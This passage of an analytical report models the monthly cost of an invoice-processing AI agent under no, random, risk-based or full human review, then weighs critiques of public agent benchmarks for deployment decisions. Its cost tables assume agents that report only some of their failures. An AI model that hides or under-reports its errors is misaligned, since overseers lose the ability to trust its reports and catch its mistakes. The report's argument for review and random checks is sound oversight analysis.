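| No deployment | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| No review | $14,650 | $10,100 | $5,550 | $6,550 | $4,700 | **$2,850** |
| Random 30% review | $12,550 | $9,100 | $5,650 | $6,530 | $5,090 | $3,640 |
| Risk-based 30% review | $8,180 | **$6,190** | **$4,190** | **$5,070** | **$4,120** | $3,160 |
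| Full review | **$7,660** | $6,770 | $5,890 | $6,490 | $5,990 | $5,500 |

When an agent processes 90% of invoices correctly, risk-based review is the cheapest option under both assumptions. Without any review, an agent that reports few of its failures costs slightly more than having no agent. If that agent's success rate falls to 85%, full review becomes the cheapest option. For an agent that reports most of its failures, review costs more than it saves once the success rate reaches 95%.

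All of these results follow from one threshold. A review costs $4, has a 90% chance of catching an unreported error, and saves $90 when it catches one, so it pays off when the chance of such an error is above 4.9%. At 90% success with few failures reported, about 21% of the risky cases and 4% of the others contain an error, so the company should review only the risky ones.

Reviewing a random sample is never the cheapest option, because its cost always lies between those of no review and full review. But the company needs some random checks to notice if the error rate changes. In the cheapest case in the table, a 5% sample would add only about $130 a month.

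The cost of an undetected error matters as much as the success rate. The next table shows which option is cheapest at 90% success.

| Cheapest option | Error cost if 10% of failures are reported | Error cost if 70% are reported |
|---|---|---|
| No review | below $31 | below $69 |
| Risk-based review | $31–$124 | $69–$331 |
| Full review | $124–$459 | $331–$1,437 |
| No deployment | above $459 | above $1,437 |

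If each error costs $100, not deploying the agent is cheapest only when its success rate is below about 72% (if it reports few of its failures) or 50% (if it reports most of them). These thresholds also assume that staff make no costly errors. When the agent reports few failures, full review leaves nine undetected errors in 1,000 cases. If staff working alone make at least nine errors in the same number of cases, a high error cost is no reason not to deploy the agent.

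The figures in the 70% columns also apply only if the agent never flags correct work. If it flagged 70% of all its work instead, staff would have to redo hundreds of correct invoices.

A company may not know which column of the first cost table applies to it. A 90% success rate in a local test of 150 invoices has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the neighbouring column could apply instead. The company could sensibly start with full review and relax it as results come in. At 90% success with few failures reported, full review costs $580 a month more than the best option.

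### Should a public benchmark ever decide deployment?

Some critics would give public benchmarks very little weight in deployment decisions. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that weak validity is a matter of scientific quality when researchers compare models, but "a governance failure" when organisations rely on the scores for deployment, safety certification or regulation. It argues that publishing a score without evidence of how well graders agree is like reporting a clinical measurement from an unvalidated instrument.

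Public bodies also lack some of the measures they need. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) derives six criteria from research on public administration. A suitable benchmark should use meaningful, realistic tasks that are linked into processes and come from public-sector work or work under similar rules, and it should report cost and fairness as well as success. The team used a language model, with checks by experts, to screen 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks, and found no benchmark that met all the criteria. A benefits office could therefore adopt an agent with a 90% success rate without knowing whether most of the failures would fall on one group of claimants.

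Concluding from such findings that a public benchmark should never decide deployment assumes that something better is available. Schwartz and Waters, who also criticise benchmarks, describe local studies as small, fragmented and hard to compare across sites. A test by one keen team in a quiet month may be no more representative of the company's work than a good specialised suite. Local tests are also expensive to build and hard to share. In the study by Pan and colleagues, the few teams with their own benchmarks had tasks too specific to reuse easily elsewhere. Schwartz and Waters propose large shared trials with real users, run by a forum they helped to set up, so they have an interest in finding fault with both benchmarks and local pilots.

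The expense of testing is easier to justify for common workflows than for rare ones. If preparing and grading each test case takes half an hour of work, or $20, 300 cases cost $6,000. In the invoice example, the agent with risk-based review saves about $3,800 a month when it reports few failures, so the test pays for itself in under two months. A workflow with 60 cases a month would save only about $230 a month and take more than two years to recover the cost of the same test.

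For such a rare workflow, a company can reasonably use a public score to decide whether to try the agent with a person approving every action. The high cost of a local test doesn't make the public score better evidence for unattended use, and the company can keep staff approval because removing it would save so little.
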